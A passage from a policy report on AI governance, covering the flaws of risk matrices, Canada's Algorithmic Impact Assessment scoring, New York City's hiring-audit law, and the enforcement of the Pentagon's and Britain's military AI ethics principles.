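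Both studies predate the general-purpose chatbots that most companies build on. Later work has focused on how people use checklists. Madaio, Chen and colleagues, in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, studied how practitioners adapt a fairness checklist to their own product, because general-purpose tools are sometimes not specific enough for a team. The Australian trial examined whether an analyst could apply the method. Neither measured whether a finished product became safer or fairer, and a randomised trial that did so would be well worth funding.

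### How a risk matrix can rank risks backwards

Frameworks that do contain thresholds often take them from a risk matrix, where a red cell means the team must act and a green cell means it may proceed. (The Australian matrix had no such grid.) But a risk matrix can rank two risks in the wrong order. Cox (2008) analysed the mathematics in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* and noted that there was little rigorous research on whether the tool improved decisions, even though military and national standards had spread it widely.

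One of Cox's examples uses an American military safety standard, MIL-STD-882C. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) retells it with the arithmetic. One fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. The first loses 1 × 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces a week, or 52.5 pounds.

| Leak | Fuel lost in a week | Frequency category | Severity category | Matrix rating |
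|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ounce, five times an hour | 52.5 lb | Highest | Negligible | Medium |
| Ten pounds, once a week | 10 lb | Highest | Marginal or critical | High |

The small leak does more than five times the damage but gets the lower rating because the top frequency category has no upper limit. An event that happens 840 times a week and one that happens once both fall into that category, so their ratings differ only by the size of a single spill.

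Software is especially prone to this error because it repeats a small mistake every time it runs. Suppose a benefits system wrongly delays a payment of $20 for 500 people a day, and once a month wrongly cancels a payment of $5,000. In a 30-day month the delays hold up $300,000 and the cancellation $5,000, but a matrix that grades severity by the single case may rate the cancellation higher. (The single loss could still be worse in human terms, if it makes somebody homeless. In that case the team should record the harm directly instead of leaving it to the money figure.)

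A risk matrix can even do worse than guesswork. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain Cox's demonstration of this with the smallest possible grid. Frequency and severity are each scored from 0 to 1, and each scale is split in the middle. The matrix rates a risk as low if both scores are low, high if both are high, and medium otherwise. Expected harm is frequency multiplied by severity. The demonstration assumes that worse events are rarer, so that the two scores always add up to the same total, say 0.75.

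A risk with a severity of 0.4 then has a frequency of 0.35. Both are below the middle, so the matrix rates the risk low, and its expected harm is 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14. A risk with a severity of 0.7 has a frequency of 0.05, and the matrix rates it medium even though its expected harm is only 0.035, a quarter of the other's. Under this assumption, every risk in the low cell has an expected harm between 0.125 and 0.141, and every risk in a medium cell has less than 0.125. The matrix therefore ranks any such pair in the wrong order, whereas a random choice would be right half the time.

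Cox then asked which ways of colouring a grid avoid the grossest contradictions. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post for project managers, sets out the three conditions:

- Every risk in a red cell must have a higher expected harm than every risk in a green cell.
- A risk that grows gradually in both likelihood and severity must pass through a middle colour on its way from green to red.
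- Risks with equal expected harm should have the same colour, at least where red and green are concerned.

A grid can't fully satisfy the third condition. Likelihood has to fall as severity rises for their product to stay the same, so a line joining risks of equal expected harm slopes downwards across the grid, while the cell borders are only vertical or horizontal. Red and green cells also can't share an edge without breaking the first condition. If they did, one of these sloping lines would cross the edge, leaving part of the green cell above the line and part of the red cell below it, so some green risks would be worse than some red ones.

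Cox proved from the three conditions that every cell in the lowest likelihood row and the lowest severity column must be green, and that no cell in the second-lowest row or column can be red. A three-by-three grid with three colours has only one valid scheme, in which the cell for the highest likelihood and severity is red, five cells are green and three are yellow. According to *Risk management* in the Journal of Petroleum Technology, most of the papers examined in one review contained inconsistently coloured matrices, in which some red cells were less risky than some yellow ones.

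Under the theorem, a consistent matrix has to colour even the worst outcome green if it falls in the lowest likelihood row, because that row includes probabilities close to zero. This is awkward for anyone worried about rare disasters. Many organisations would refuse to do it, and they may be right, but their matrix would then no longer rank risks by expected harm. A ministry that wants to rule out an outcome, however unlikely, should write a prohibition instead.

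It is less certain how often the problem occurs in practice. Vatanpour and colleagues built a matrix for 12 infections that patients in Canada could catch from donated blood, using frequencies reported between 1987 and 1996. The more severe infections were much rarer, with a correlation of −0.81, which is the situation Cox had warned about. The matrix still separated the medium risks from the low ones correctly, but it was so coarse that the low category held risks that differed a thousandfold. The researchers found a reversal only after they added four invented infections that fitted the pattern of the real data. One of these was rated medium with a calculated risk of 0.21, while a real virus with a risk of 3 was rated low.

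They concluded that a matrix should inform a decision but not determine it. Krisper goes further and wants to replace matrices with numerical estimates that state their uncertainty. Krisper is right about harms with good records, such as error rates in a system already in service, because a team gains nothing by converting figures it already has into colours. A new system may have no such figures, and a precise probability of, say, wrongful arrest would be invented. In that case, it is more honest to give a wide range than a single number or a colour.

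A risk matrix still helps a team list its worries on one page and start arguing about them. It works best when the more likely risks are also the more severe, because most risks then fall into the two corners that the grid ranks reliably. It is poor at ranking risks in neighbouring cells. Wolters Kluwer, an information and software company, advises mapping accident scenarios and checking that the critical controls work instead of spending time on such close comparisons. A framework that uses a matrix to decide whether a project can proceed should at least put an upper limit on its top frequency category and require the team to multiply frequency by severity for any two risks that compete for the same money.

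### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's federal government adds up points to decide how strict its requirements for an automated system will be. Its directive covers any system that makes or helps make an administrative decision about a client, such as whether to grant a benefit or a permit. The responsible assistant deputy minister must ensure that the department completes an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publishes the result before the system goes into service. The directive took effect in April 2019 and applies to systems that departments developed or bought after April 2020.

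The current rules, in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, turn the answers into duties in four stages. First, 65 questions about risk produce a raw score of up to 169. Second, 41 questions about safeguards produce a mitigation score of up to 77. If the project earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, the tool takes 15% off the raw score. Third, the tool converts the result to a percentage and assigns an impact level: Level I up to 25%, Level II up to 50%, Level III up to 75%, and Level IV above that. Fourth, the directive lists what the department must do at each level.

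Suppose a department plans a system that recommends which applications for a disability benefit to refuse, and its answers score as follows:

| Area | Questions | Maximum | This project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 8 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 28 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 24 |
| Raw score | 65 | 169 | 88 |

The raw score of 88 is 52% of the maximum, which puts the project at Level III. The project needs 62 mitigation points to earn the deduction, since 80% of 77 is 61.6. With 61 points it stays at Level III, but with 62 the tool subtracts 13.2 points, which lowers the score to 74.8, or 44% of the maximum, and moves the project to Level II.

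That one point changes the duties considerably. Under the directive's 2023 text, a human must make the final decision at Level III, staff must complete training courses, and the deputy head, the department's most senior official, must approve the system before it operates. At Level II, the system may decide without direct human involvement, staff need only documentation, and the directive requires no special approval. Expert review remains compulsory at Level II, because the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* applies it to Levels II, III and IV. At Level IV, the Treasury Board itself, a committee of ministers, must approve the system.

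The Canadian assessment has a trigger, a named official, and, for the riskier systems, someone who can refuse permission. Few AI ethics questionnaires have all three. However, the assessment's arithmetic has weaknesses.

The most obvious problem is the instruction to choose the lowest-scoring option when a team does not know the answer to a question. In the example, if the team could not answer questions that would have added four points, the raw score would be 84, or 49.7%, and the project would land at Level II without any safeguards. A team therefore benefits from leaving questions unresearched. Scoring unknown answers at the maximum would reverse this incentive, because the team could later lower its score by doing the research.

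Adding up points also lets low scores in some areas offset a high score in another. A project that scored the maximum on all 20 questions about impact and zero on the rest would reach only 31% and Level II. No real project would score that way, but a system with simple technology and clean data could do grave harm to people without triggering the requirement for a human decision. The government could fix this by having certain answers, such as that a wrong decision would be irreversible, automatically place a project in Level III.

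A few points can change which requirements apply to a system. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps process claims give a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. The system was rated Level I, where the directive requires no peer review and no notice to the people affected. The government scored it under older rules, and an earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had a maximum raw score of 126, of which 30 points is 24%. Two more points would have put the system at Level II.

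Since then the questionnaire has grown from 51 risk questions to 65, and from 34 mitigation questions to 41. Staff responsible for the tool told the World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group, that it was a work in progress. Revisions have let the government correct faults, but they also mean the same system may receive a different level in a different year.

The little public evidence on whether departments comply is not reassuring. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's draft *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists peer review and the timing of publication among the directive's "challenges and risks". A stated goal of the Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) was to increase and verify compliance. Officials proposed that an assistant deputy minister approve each assessment and, before launch, send the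 Secretariat a summary of how the system meets the directive, and that the Secretariat publish an annual digest of these summaries.

Officials described the report as a new requirement, so for more than five years a binding rule had applied to departments without their having to confirm to the Secretariat that they were following it. The government appears to have adopted at least part of the proposal, since it now instructs departments to approve their assessments as well as review and update them. Officials also suggested deleting the directive's section on consequences, arguing that a broader policy already covered them. The deletion may make the directive tidier, but a manager who reads only the directive would no longer see that a breach has a penalty.

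### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 is legally binding, unlike most AI ethics frameworks. The city council passed it in 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023. It covers automated tools that employers use to choose candidates for hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates, and it faces fines of up to $1,500 for each violation.

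To calculate the impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group, the auditor divides the group's selection rate by the rate of the group that the tool selects most often. If a tool picks 40 of every 100 men and 24 of every 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 24 divided by 40, or 0.6. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 defines the ratio precisely but sets no threshold for it. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 complies with the law and can keep using the tool, unless someone brings a case under ordinary discrimination law.

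The larger gap is in the definition of a tool. The law applies only where software substantially assists or replaces an employer's discretion. The city's rules interpret this narrowly to mean that the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Only the employer knows how much weight its recruiters give to a score. If it decides that they weigh interviews just as heavily, it can conclude that the law does not apply, and it need not tell anyone.

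For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the documents that the law requires. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, under 5% of the total, and notices to candidates from 13. The researchers could not say how many of the others had broken the law, because outsiders cannot tell whether an employer without an audit report is in breach, does not use such software, or has decided that its software falls outside the definition. They called this condition "null compliance".

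The city's enforcement did little to distinguish these cases. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law. The department had received only two complaints. It had looked at 32 companies and found one instance of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential instances at the same companies. When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, three-quarters did not reach the right place. Candidates who never receive a notice have little reason to complain, so a department that waits for complaints will hear least about employers that disclose nothing.

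Canada's directive handles scope better because it covers systems that assist human judgement as well as those that replace it. A department therefore cannot avoid the directive by saying that an official also looked at the file. New York could close its gap without rewriting the definition. The city could require every employer that uses software to score or rank candidates to file a short signed statement that either attaches an audit or explains why the law does not apply. An employer that filed nothing would be in breach, and inspectors could check a sample of the explanations.

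### Do precise criteria invite box-ticking?

A threshold shows a team the minimum it has to do. Staff who might have thought hard about an open question can stop once they reach the number, and managers who want to launch will reward them for it. The practitioners who spoke to Madaio and colleagues had seen this in software security, where people completed a compliance checklist and wrongly believed that their product was secure. Similarly, before several airline crashes in the 1980s, crews skipped or merged pre-flight checks that seemed redundant and missed critical actions.

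Some evidence from New York supports the objection. Nearly all the audits that Wright and colleagues found reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers whose tools scored worse had a strong reason to decide that the law did not cover them. If they did, the familiar 0.8 benchmark influenced which results the public saw, even though it was not in the law. Departments face similar temptations under the Canadian scoring rules, at 62 mitigation points and at every unanswered question, but no published evidence establishes how often they give in.

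Vague criteria did not protect anyone in these cases, though. New York employers could avoid the law through its least precise part, the judgement about how much a score counts. The ACM code, which has no number to game, had no detectable effect on what developers said they would do. Teams did start to hold back products over accessibility, where the company had a clear list. Aviation researchers responded to the misuse of checklists by redesigning them to fit the way crews worked, with one pilot reading out each item and the other confirming it.

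Box-ticking is easiest when the person who ticks the box also supplies the evidence. Under the traceability clause, the ministry makes the recordings and picks 200 alerts at random, so the contractor can't prepare for only those alerts. The contractor's simplest way to pass is to keep good logs for every alert, which is what the ministry wanted.

Some matters are still better left as open questions, particularly early in a project, when nobody yet knows what could go wrong. A framework can list these separately for discussion and reserve its pass-or-fail criteria for a few properties that an outsider can check. Before issuing a criterion, the drafter should try to describe a realistic system that would fail it, then ask a developer how they would get that system through anyway. If the drafter can't think of a system that would fail, or the developer finds an easy way around the criterion,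 it needs another draft.

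## Naming an owner: the Pentagon's principles and the British directive

A criterion has little effect unless somebody applies it and can hold up a project that fails it. The United States and Britain each adopted five ethical principles for military AI, then took years to decide who should be responsible for them. The Pentagon adopted its principles in February 2020. By the end of 2025 it had put an office in charge of policy on them, but had not given that office explicit power to stop a project. Britain adopted its principles in 2022, and two years later issued mandatory rules and made named senior officers responsible for them.

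### Authority, staff and a place in the chain

The owner of a framework needs the authority to stop a project and enough staff to examine it. The owner also needs a place in the chain of approvals, so that a project has to reach the owner before it can continue.

Suppose the ministry that is buying drone-video software appoints a director of responsible AI. If the director has authority and staff but no place in the chain, he or she may not hear of the software until soldiers are using it. Stopping it then means taking away a tool they rely on, which few superiors will support. The programme manager can file the objections of a director who has a place in the chain but no authority, and carry on.

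A shortage of staff is harder to see from outside, because an organisation chart shows the director's post whether or not anyone works under it. If the ministry starts 300 AI projects a year and a proper review takes one analyst ten working days, two analysts who each work 220 days a year can review 44 projects, or about 15%. The director must then approve the rest unread, delay them all, or choose which ones to examine. Choosing is sensible as long as the director does it, because if teams volunteer for review, the director will mostly see the careful ones.

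### From recommendations to principles

The American principles began with the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the secretary of defense. At the Defense Department's request, the board spent more than a year developing them and published its recommendations in October 2019. It proposed that military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable, and asked the department to adopt these principles through official channels.

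The secretary adopted the principles in a memorandum of 21 February 2020. *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (Lopez, 2020) announced the decision four days later. The board had its answer within four months, but the organisers of the Australian workshop never got a formal one.

The department changed some of the board's wording, replacing "should" with "will". But where the board wanted deliberate steps to "avoid" unintended bias that would harm people, the department promised steps to "minimize" it. "Minimize" is more realistic, since nobody can guarantee a system without bias, but it is also harder to fail, because a team that has reduced bias only slightly can say that it is minimizing it.

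The principles named no official to judge such a claim. The department asked the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then its main AI office, to coordinate the work. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), a briefing for American lawmakers, the centre's founding memo of 2018 had already made it responsible for coordinating AI projects of more than $15 million a year. That figure settled which projects the centre ought to know about, but those projects did not need its approval.

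### The pathway and the toolkit

In February 2022 the department merged the centre and three other organisations into the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). That June it published the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway*, which divides the work of applying the principles into 64 "lines of effort", the military term for groups of related tasks. Diane Staheli, the official who saw the pathway through to publication, also planned to expand the responsible AI team, according to CDAO's profile *RAI Chief Diane Staheli*.

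The pathway gave officials far more to do than the five principles had, and it assigned the tasks to particular offices. But many of the tasks were to write, teach or set up something, and an office can finish those on time without anyone rejecting a system.

One of the pathway's products was the Responsible AI Toolkit, a website that the CDAO opened to project teams in November 2023. It drew on several earlier sources, including worksheets from the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces. Its main assessment is called SHIELD, after the initials of six activities. A team building the drone-video software might work through them like this:

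1. **Set foundations.** The team finds out which laws and principles apply and writes "statements of concern", for example that the software may mistake ambulances for military trucks.
2. **Hone operationalizations.** It turns each concern into something it can measure, such as the share of ambulances that the software labels as trucks.
3. **Improve and innovate.** It looks for ways to reduce the problem, such as adding footage of ambulances to the training data.
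4. **Evaluate status.** It tests whether the changes worked.
5. **Log for traceability.** It records what it decided and why.
6. **Detect via continuous monitoring.** It watches for the problem once the software is in use.

This is a better tool than the Australian checklist because it helps the team turn its concerns into measurements. However, the team itself writes the concerns, chooses the measures and decides whether the results are good enough. ExecutiveGov reported at the launch that the assessments are also modular, so a team can use the parts that suit its project.

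Craig Martell, then head of the CDAO, called responsible AI "foundational for anything that the DoD builds and ships", but the office described the toolkit as "a voluntary process". CDAO's *Responsible AI*, a web page still up in late 2025, went further than Martell, stating that the department does not develop or deploy AI capabilities "unless they are aligned" with the principles. The page names no official who confirms the alignment, and a team that never opened the toolkit could reasonably believe its system was aligned.

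There was a case for making the first version voluntary. Teams may write down their worries more frankly when nobody can use the list to block their project, and the CDAO planned to keep improving the toolkit based on users' comments. A compulsory first version would have forced hundreds of teams to work around its mistakes. But a trial period needs an end date, after which some projects must complete the assessment and send it to someone outside the team.

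### What the Inspector General found

The department's internal watchdog, the DoD Inspector General (2024), published an evaluation of the CDAO's work on 14 November 2024. The evaluators had planned to examine the CDAO's policy work and how it bought and developed AI. They found so much policy unfinished that they evaluated only the policy work and left the purchasing for a possible later evaluation.

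The most important missing document was the office's charter. The Department of Defense's *Memorandum on the Initial Operating Capability*, dated 1 February 2022, ordered a review of the department's authorities over AI by 1 May and a chartering directive by 1 June. A companion paper, the Department of Defense's *Memorandum on Role Clarity for the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer*, left the details of who did what to that charter. In June 2024, two years after the deadline, the charter and the instruction that would put it into effect were still drafts.

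Officials told the evaluators that the delay had two causes: the charter needed a great deal of coordination across the department, and the administrative office that publishes policy was short of staff. The evaluation records no opposition to the principles. A framework can evidently stall for two years without anyone arguing against it if it has to pass through an understaffed office with no particular interest in it.

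The delay left people unsure who was in charge. The 2022 memo had made the CDAO responsible for "enabling digital infrastructure", but the department's chief information officer was already responsible for information systems. The two offices disagreed about what "infrastructure" covered, especially for cloud systems that include AI, and both worried that their responsibilities overlapped. The evaluators also found more than 60 authoritative documents that still named one of the four merged organisations as their owner, so an engineer with a question about a rule could be directed to an office that no longer existed. The drafts of the charter and the instruction dealt with six of these documents.

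Some of this improved during the evaluation. In March 2024 the chief information officer handed over two instructions on data sharing, and the two offices began building a joint database of AI spending. An administrative official still told the evaluators that the charter was "key" because with it "everyone will understand the rules of the road".

The CDAO neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendations. It accepted that the department might not be getting the full benefit of AI, but wanted the evaluators to say in the report that the department's "siloed structure" was the cause. They refused because they had no evidence for this.

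The evaluators read documents and interviewed officials from four offices, so the evaluation is strong evidence about the department's paperwork but weak evidence about its projects. They did not check how many teams had used the toolkit, or whether a bad system had got through because of the confusion. Their stated worry was that the department might miss the benefits of AI, which is a separate question from whether it was following its ethical principles.

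### The charter and the missing instruction

The department issued the charter on 18 November 2024, four days after the evaluation came out and more than 29 months late. An official in the Inspector General's office told Federal News Network that the evaluation had helped speed up the charter. The timing is consistent with this, although a document that needed so much coordination must have been nearly finished when the evaluation came out.

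The charter is a Department of Defense directive, *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2024). It lists 41 responsibilities, the first of which is to accelerate the adoption of data, analytics and AI. The thirteenth is to lead policy on AI assurance, including how the department applies the ethical principles. After almost five years, the principles had an official in charge of policy on them, but that official's leading duty was to get AI into use faster.

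On paper, the officer has considerable powers. The officer can issue instructions assigning duties to the rest of the department, after consulting the other offices, and can obtain reports and information from them. Within the assigned area, the officer may exercise all the authority of the secretary of defense, except where a law or executive order reserves it.

The charter gives the officer much less authority over individual projects. The officer takes part in the boards that review military requirements when AI is involved, and advises the senior council above them. The officer also "informs" the chief information officer's certification of technology budgets and provides "guidance and assistance" on acquisition. None of these provisions allows the officer to delay a purchase or a fielding decision.

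A chief could argue that the general grant of the secretary's authority includes the power to stop a project. But a service such as the Army could answer that the charter never mentions that power, and the chief would have to make the case through the secretary of the Army, because communications to the military departments must go through their secretaries. One more sentence in the charter would have settled the question: "The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer may suspend the fielding of an AI system that has not met the department's ethical principles, and only the deputy secretary may lift the suspension, in writing."

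The charter also cancelled the 2018 memo that had set the $15 million threshold, and it sets no new threshold. A project manager cannot tell from the charter how large a project must be before the office expects to be told about it.

The instruction on AI activities might have filled these gaps, since it would have been the natural place to set out what everyone besides the CDAO must do. The charter sets out the CDAO's own powers. Late in 2024 another administrative agency was reviewing the draft instruction, and the Inspector General's office expected it shortly. The department appears never to have issued it. The draft's number began with 8410. In September 2026 *DoW Issuances*, the Department of War's official list of instructions, had three under that number, on internet addresses, network operations and network management. None of the department's other information technology instructions,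 which are also in the 8000 series, is about AI activities in general. Unless the department issued the instruction under an unrelated number, the CDAO has had a charter since 2024 but no general rule to enforce.

| Document | Deadline | State in June 2024 | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter of the AI office | 1 June 2022 | Draft | Issued 18 November 2024 |
| Instruction on AI activities | None reported | Draft | Apparently never issued |
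| Plan for carrying out the 2023 AI adoption strategy | None reported | Draft | Final version given to the Inspector General by November 2024 |

The department has a firmer procedure for certain autonomous weapons, which senior officials must approve under a separate order, Directive 3000.09. The directive does not cover most military AI, such as software that sorts intelligence or predicts engine failures.

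### The office moves down a level

On 14 August 2025, nine months after the charter appeared, Deputy Secretary Stephen Feinberg made the CDAO report to the under secretary for research and engineering. Until then, the officer had reported to the secretary under the charter and to the deputy secretary in practice. The Congressional Research Service called the change "an effective demotion".

Feinberg's memo required all actions to "accelerate, not impede" the fielding of AI, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg orders major shakeup in Pentagon's AI enterprise*, and a defence official promised that the move would not add layers of review. The memo gave the under secretary 60 days to produce a new AI strategy and 120 days to recommend changes to the charter. The second deadline fell on 12 December 2025, little more than a year after the department had finally issued the charter.

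Some former officials told Breaking Defense (2025) that people might see the move as a demotion for the office. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, thought that if an office was taken away from the deputy secretary, the armed forces would hear "This isn't a priority", whatever the intention. The move also affects enforcement, because when the officer and a service disagree about a risky system, the officer now has to persuade the under secretary before the dispute can reach anyone with authority over both.

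There is a reasonable argument for the new position. The CDAO's statement (CDAO, 2025) presented the move as a way to speed up the department's adoption of AI, and the office's acting deputy said much the same in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). The move could also help an ethics requirement. Under the charter, the officer needed the under secretary's cooperation to get AI into the department's engineering policies. An owner who works alongside the engineers may also hear of a flaw while it is still easy to fix.

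The Defense Innovation Unit's experience counts against the move. That unit also reported to the under secretary for a time, and senior officials reportedly said the arrangement "impeded its influence". Congress ordered the unit's director to report directly to the secretary. The Congressional Research Service points out that Congress could do the same for the AI officer.

The CDAO was also losing people. By the summer of 2025 it had abolished its chief technology officer's directorate, which had a budget of more than $340 million in fiscal 2024 (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon's AI office eliminates CTO directorate in pursuit of 'efficiencies'*). An official said that this had "minimal mission impact" because the other directorates had their own technical staff. Defense One (2025) found that the CDAO had lost nearly 60% of its workers, including two top architects, and that the cuts had badly hurt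 its effort to modernise Advana, the department's main data platform. Neither figure shows how many ethics staff left, but they suggest that an office losing its engineers would have struggled to examine other people's systems closely, even with a clear order to do so.

The office's leadership also changed quickly. Martell resigned early in 2024, DefenseScoop reported, and Radha Plumb ran the office from that April to January 2025. Douglas Matty took over in the spring and was leaving by December, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon AI chief departing to work on Golden Dome effort* (2025). His departure left the office with an acting head again in the same month that the proposals for its new charter were due.

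It is unclear what became of the responsible AI division. An organisation chart dated 13 February 2025 still shows a responsible AI unit, apparently under the deputy for policy (CDAO, 2025). By 2026 the CDAO's public list of leaders included no responsible AI post. CDAO's *Organization*, its account of its own work from the same year, promises systems that are "secure and responsible" but mentions no division that checks them. The unit may have closed, or it may survive under another name at a level too junior for the list. Either way, an engineer outside the office who had an ethical concern would have struggled to find out whom to call. Under a January 2026 strategy, the office was to remove obstacles to the use of AI.

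### The British directive

Britain started later than the United States. Its Ministry of Defence published a policy statement called *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* in June 2022, the same month as the American pathway. The statement's five principles are human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. They resemble the five American principles and were no easier to enforce on their own. The ministry also had a panel of outside experts on AI ethics, but its role was only advisory.

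The ministry issued the rule in November 2024 as JSP 936, a Joint Service Publication, which is a rulebook for the whole ministry and the armed forces. Part 1 of these rulebooks contains direction that people must follow, and Part 2 contains guidance. The ministry put its AI requirements in Part 1, which made them compulsory for its own staff. The Pentagon issued its charter in the same month, but the charter describes an official's job. JSP 936 sets requirements for the people who run AI projects, which is roughly what the missing American instruction might have done.

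JSP 936 also has each of the ministry's main organisations appoint its own Responsible AI Senior Officer, who oversees how that organisation meets the requirements. A Royal Navy team can therefore take a question to someone in the Navy, who probably knows the ships and the budget involved.

This arrangement puts the officers closer to projects than the Pentagon's AI office was. But an officer inside the Navy answers to the same leaders and faces the same delivery dates as the teams under review. A central office can be more independent, though it may hear about problems late. The ministry could get some of both advantages by letting its senior officers take a disagreement straight to an official outside their organisation.

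The directive is less clear about who can stop a project. The ministry's ordinary approval bodies decide whether to fund, accept and field equipment, and being the Responsible AI Senior Officer does not by itself give someone a veto over those decisions. The directive also makes an allowance for teams that cannot yet comply. This is sensible for a system already in service when the rules arrived, since switching it off overnight might be dangerous. For a new system, a team could use the allowance to postpone compliance indefinitely unless somebody sets a deadline.

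In 2025 the ministry published a report on the progress of this work. No public record appears to name a project that the British directive or the American principles have stopped or forced into a redesign. Defence ministries keep many decisions secret, so either one may have refused a project without disclosing it. JSP 936 was also only about a year old at the end of 2025, and a large equipment project can take longer than that to move between approvals.

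| What an owner needs | United States, end of 2025 | Britain, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to stop a project | None stated; a general grant of the secretary's authority might cover it | Rules are mandatory, but stopping a project is up to the ordinary approval bodies |
| Staff | A responsible AI unit on the February 2025 chart, with its later status unclear; heavy staff losses in the office as a whole | Senior officers in the ministry's main organisations |
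| Place in the approval chain | Advice to requirements boards; a voluntary toolkit for project teams | Requirements that apply to projects directly, with an officer nearby to oversee them |

Britain supplied more of what an owner needs, mainly because it wrote down what projects must do and placed responsible officers close to them. The Pentagon started earlier, had a more detailed toolkit, and gave its officer greater powers on paper. Either country could make its arrangement easier to judge by publishing each year how many AI projects its officials reviewed, sent back and refused, and how often superiors overruled those officials. If the last three figures stayed at zero for several years, Parliament or Congress would have good reason to ask whether the reviews had any effect.

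## Why staff and managers do not use the framework

A framework's owner can review only the projects that somebody brings forward. Project staff have to open the review form, admit what worries them and leave time for an answer, and many don't. In interviews, people who work on AI ethics say that most of their colleagues don't object to the principles but are busy with the goals their managers measure and reward, which seldom include AI ethics.

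### Policies that nobody follows and policies that achieve little

Sociologists use the word decoupling for the separation of an organisation's formal policy from what its staff do. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, used the idea to explain why organisations keep elaborate rules and departments that barely affect the work. They argued that an organisation often adopts such structures because the law, public opinion or a profession expects it to. The structures give the organisation legitimacy, which helps it raise money and survive whether or not the work improves.

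Once adopted, the rules get in the way of the work because they take time to follow and are often too general to fit the case at hand. The organisation could drop them and lose legitimacy, or admit that nobody follows them, which would look worse. Meyer and Rowan thought it usually keeps the rules and stops looking closely at the work. Managers leave tasks to professionals, describe goals vaguely and make inspection a formality. In their account, hospitals defined their job as treating patients and tried to ignore information on cure rates.

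This can happen without anyone lying. Everyone assumes that everyone else is acting in good faith, and Meyer and Rowan allowed that this assumption may even bring out people's best efforts. An inspection undermines the assumption and lowers morale, which helps to explain why a product manager who believes in fairness can still take a fairness review as an accusation.

The theory also predicts that decoupling will be worst where outsiders cannot easily judge the result. A buyer can inspect a car, but it is much harder to tell whether a school has taught its pupils anything. The ethics of an AI system are similarly hard to judge, since a person refused a loan cannot tell from one decision whether the software is biased. Meyer and Rowan also mention large defence contractors, which may be paid for following agreed procedures even if the product is ineffective. An ethics assurance plan could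 easily become another of these procedures.

*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) distinguishes two kinds of decoupling. In a policy–practice gap, the organisation adopts a policy but staff do not carry it out. In a means–ends gap, staff carry out the policy but it does little for its stated purpose. Bromley and Powell argued that the means–ends gap had become the more common and more serious problem, as outside pressure pushed organisations to do what their policies said. An organisation with a means–ends gap adds offices and procedures, reforms itself constantly and diverts resources from its main goals.

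*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) describes a technology company that had a fairness team. A director there said he had never needed to consult it and that ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed, although academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also contacted ten product managers at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one of them had heard of a responsible AI team at their company.

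*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes something closer to a means–ends gap. A governance team had written templates and step-by-step instructions, built training modules and coached staff through them. Staff outside the team still did not see why any of it mattered to their work. When the researchers asked a data scientist about possible concerns with a project, the data scientist answered at once that there were none. (The case is not a pure one, because somebody who dismisses the question has arguably not carried out the policy either.)

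The two gaps need different remedies. A company can close the first by making the review compulsory. That would not close the second, because the data scientist would still write "none" on the form. Somebody outside the project would have to check a sample of the "none" answers and send back the careless ones.

### What people inside organisations report

Several groups of researchers have interviewed staff about the obstacles they face. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) draws on interviews from late 2019 with people working on responsible AI in industry. *Mapping and Mitigating the Pains of Responsible Artificial Intelligence Implementation* (Viganò, Hauser and colleagues, 2025) draws on similar interviews held in Switzerland in 2024. Another set of interviews, from December 2019 to July 2020, covered financial organisations that had adopted AI principles.

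| Interviews | People | How the researchers found them | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakova and colleagues | 26, from 19 organisations, mostly in the United States | Contacts and referrals | Most organisations act only under outside pressure, and nobody clearly answers for the work |
| Financial organisations | 49, from 24 organisations in 11 countries | AI ethics leaders and people they suggested | Eleven components may affect whether staff adopt the principles |
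| Ali and colleagues | 25, mainly ethics workers at technology companies | A list of professionals, referrals and LinkedIn | Launches, performance metrics and reorganisations get in the way |
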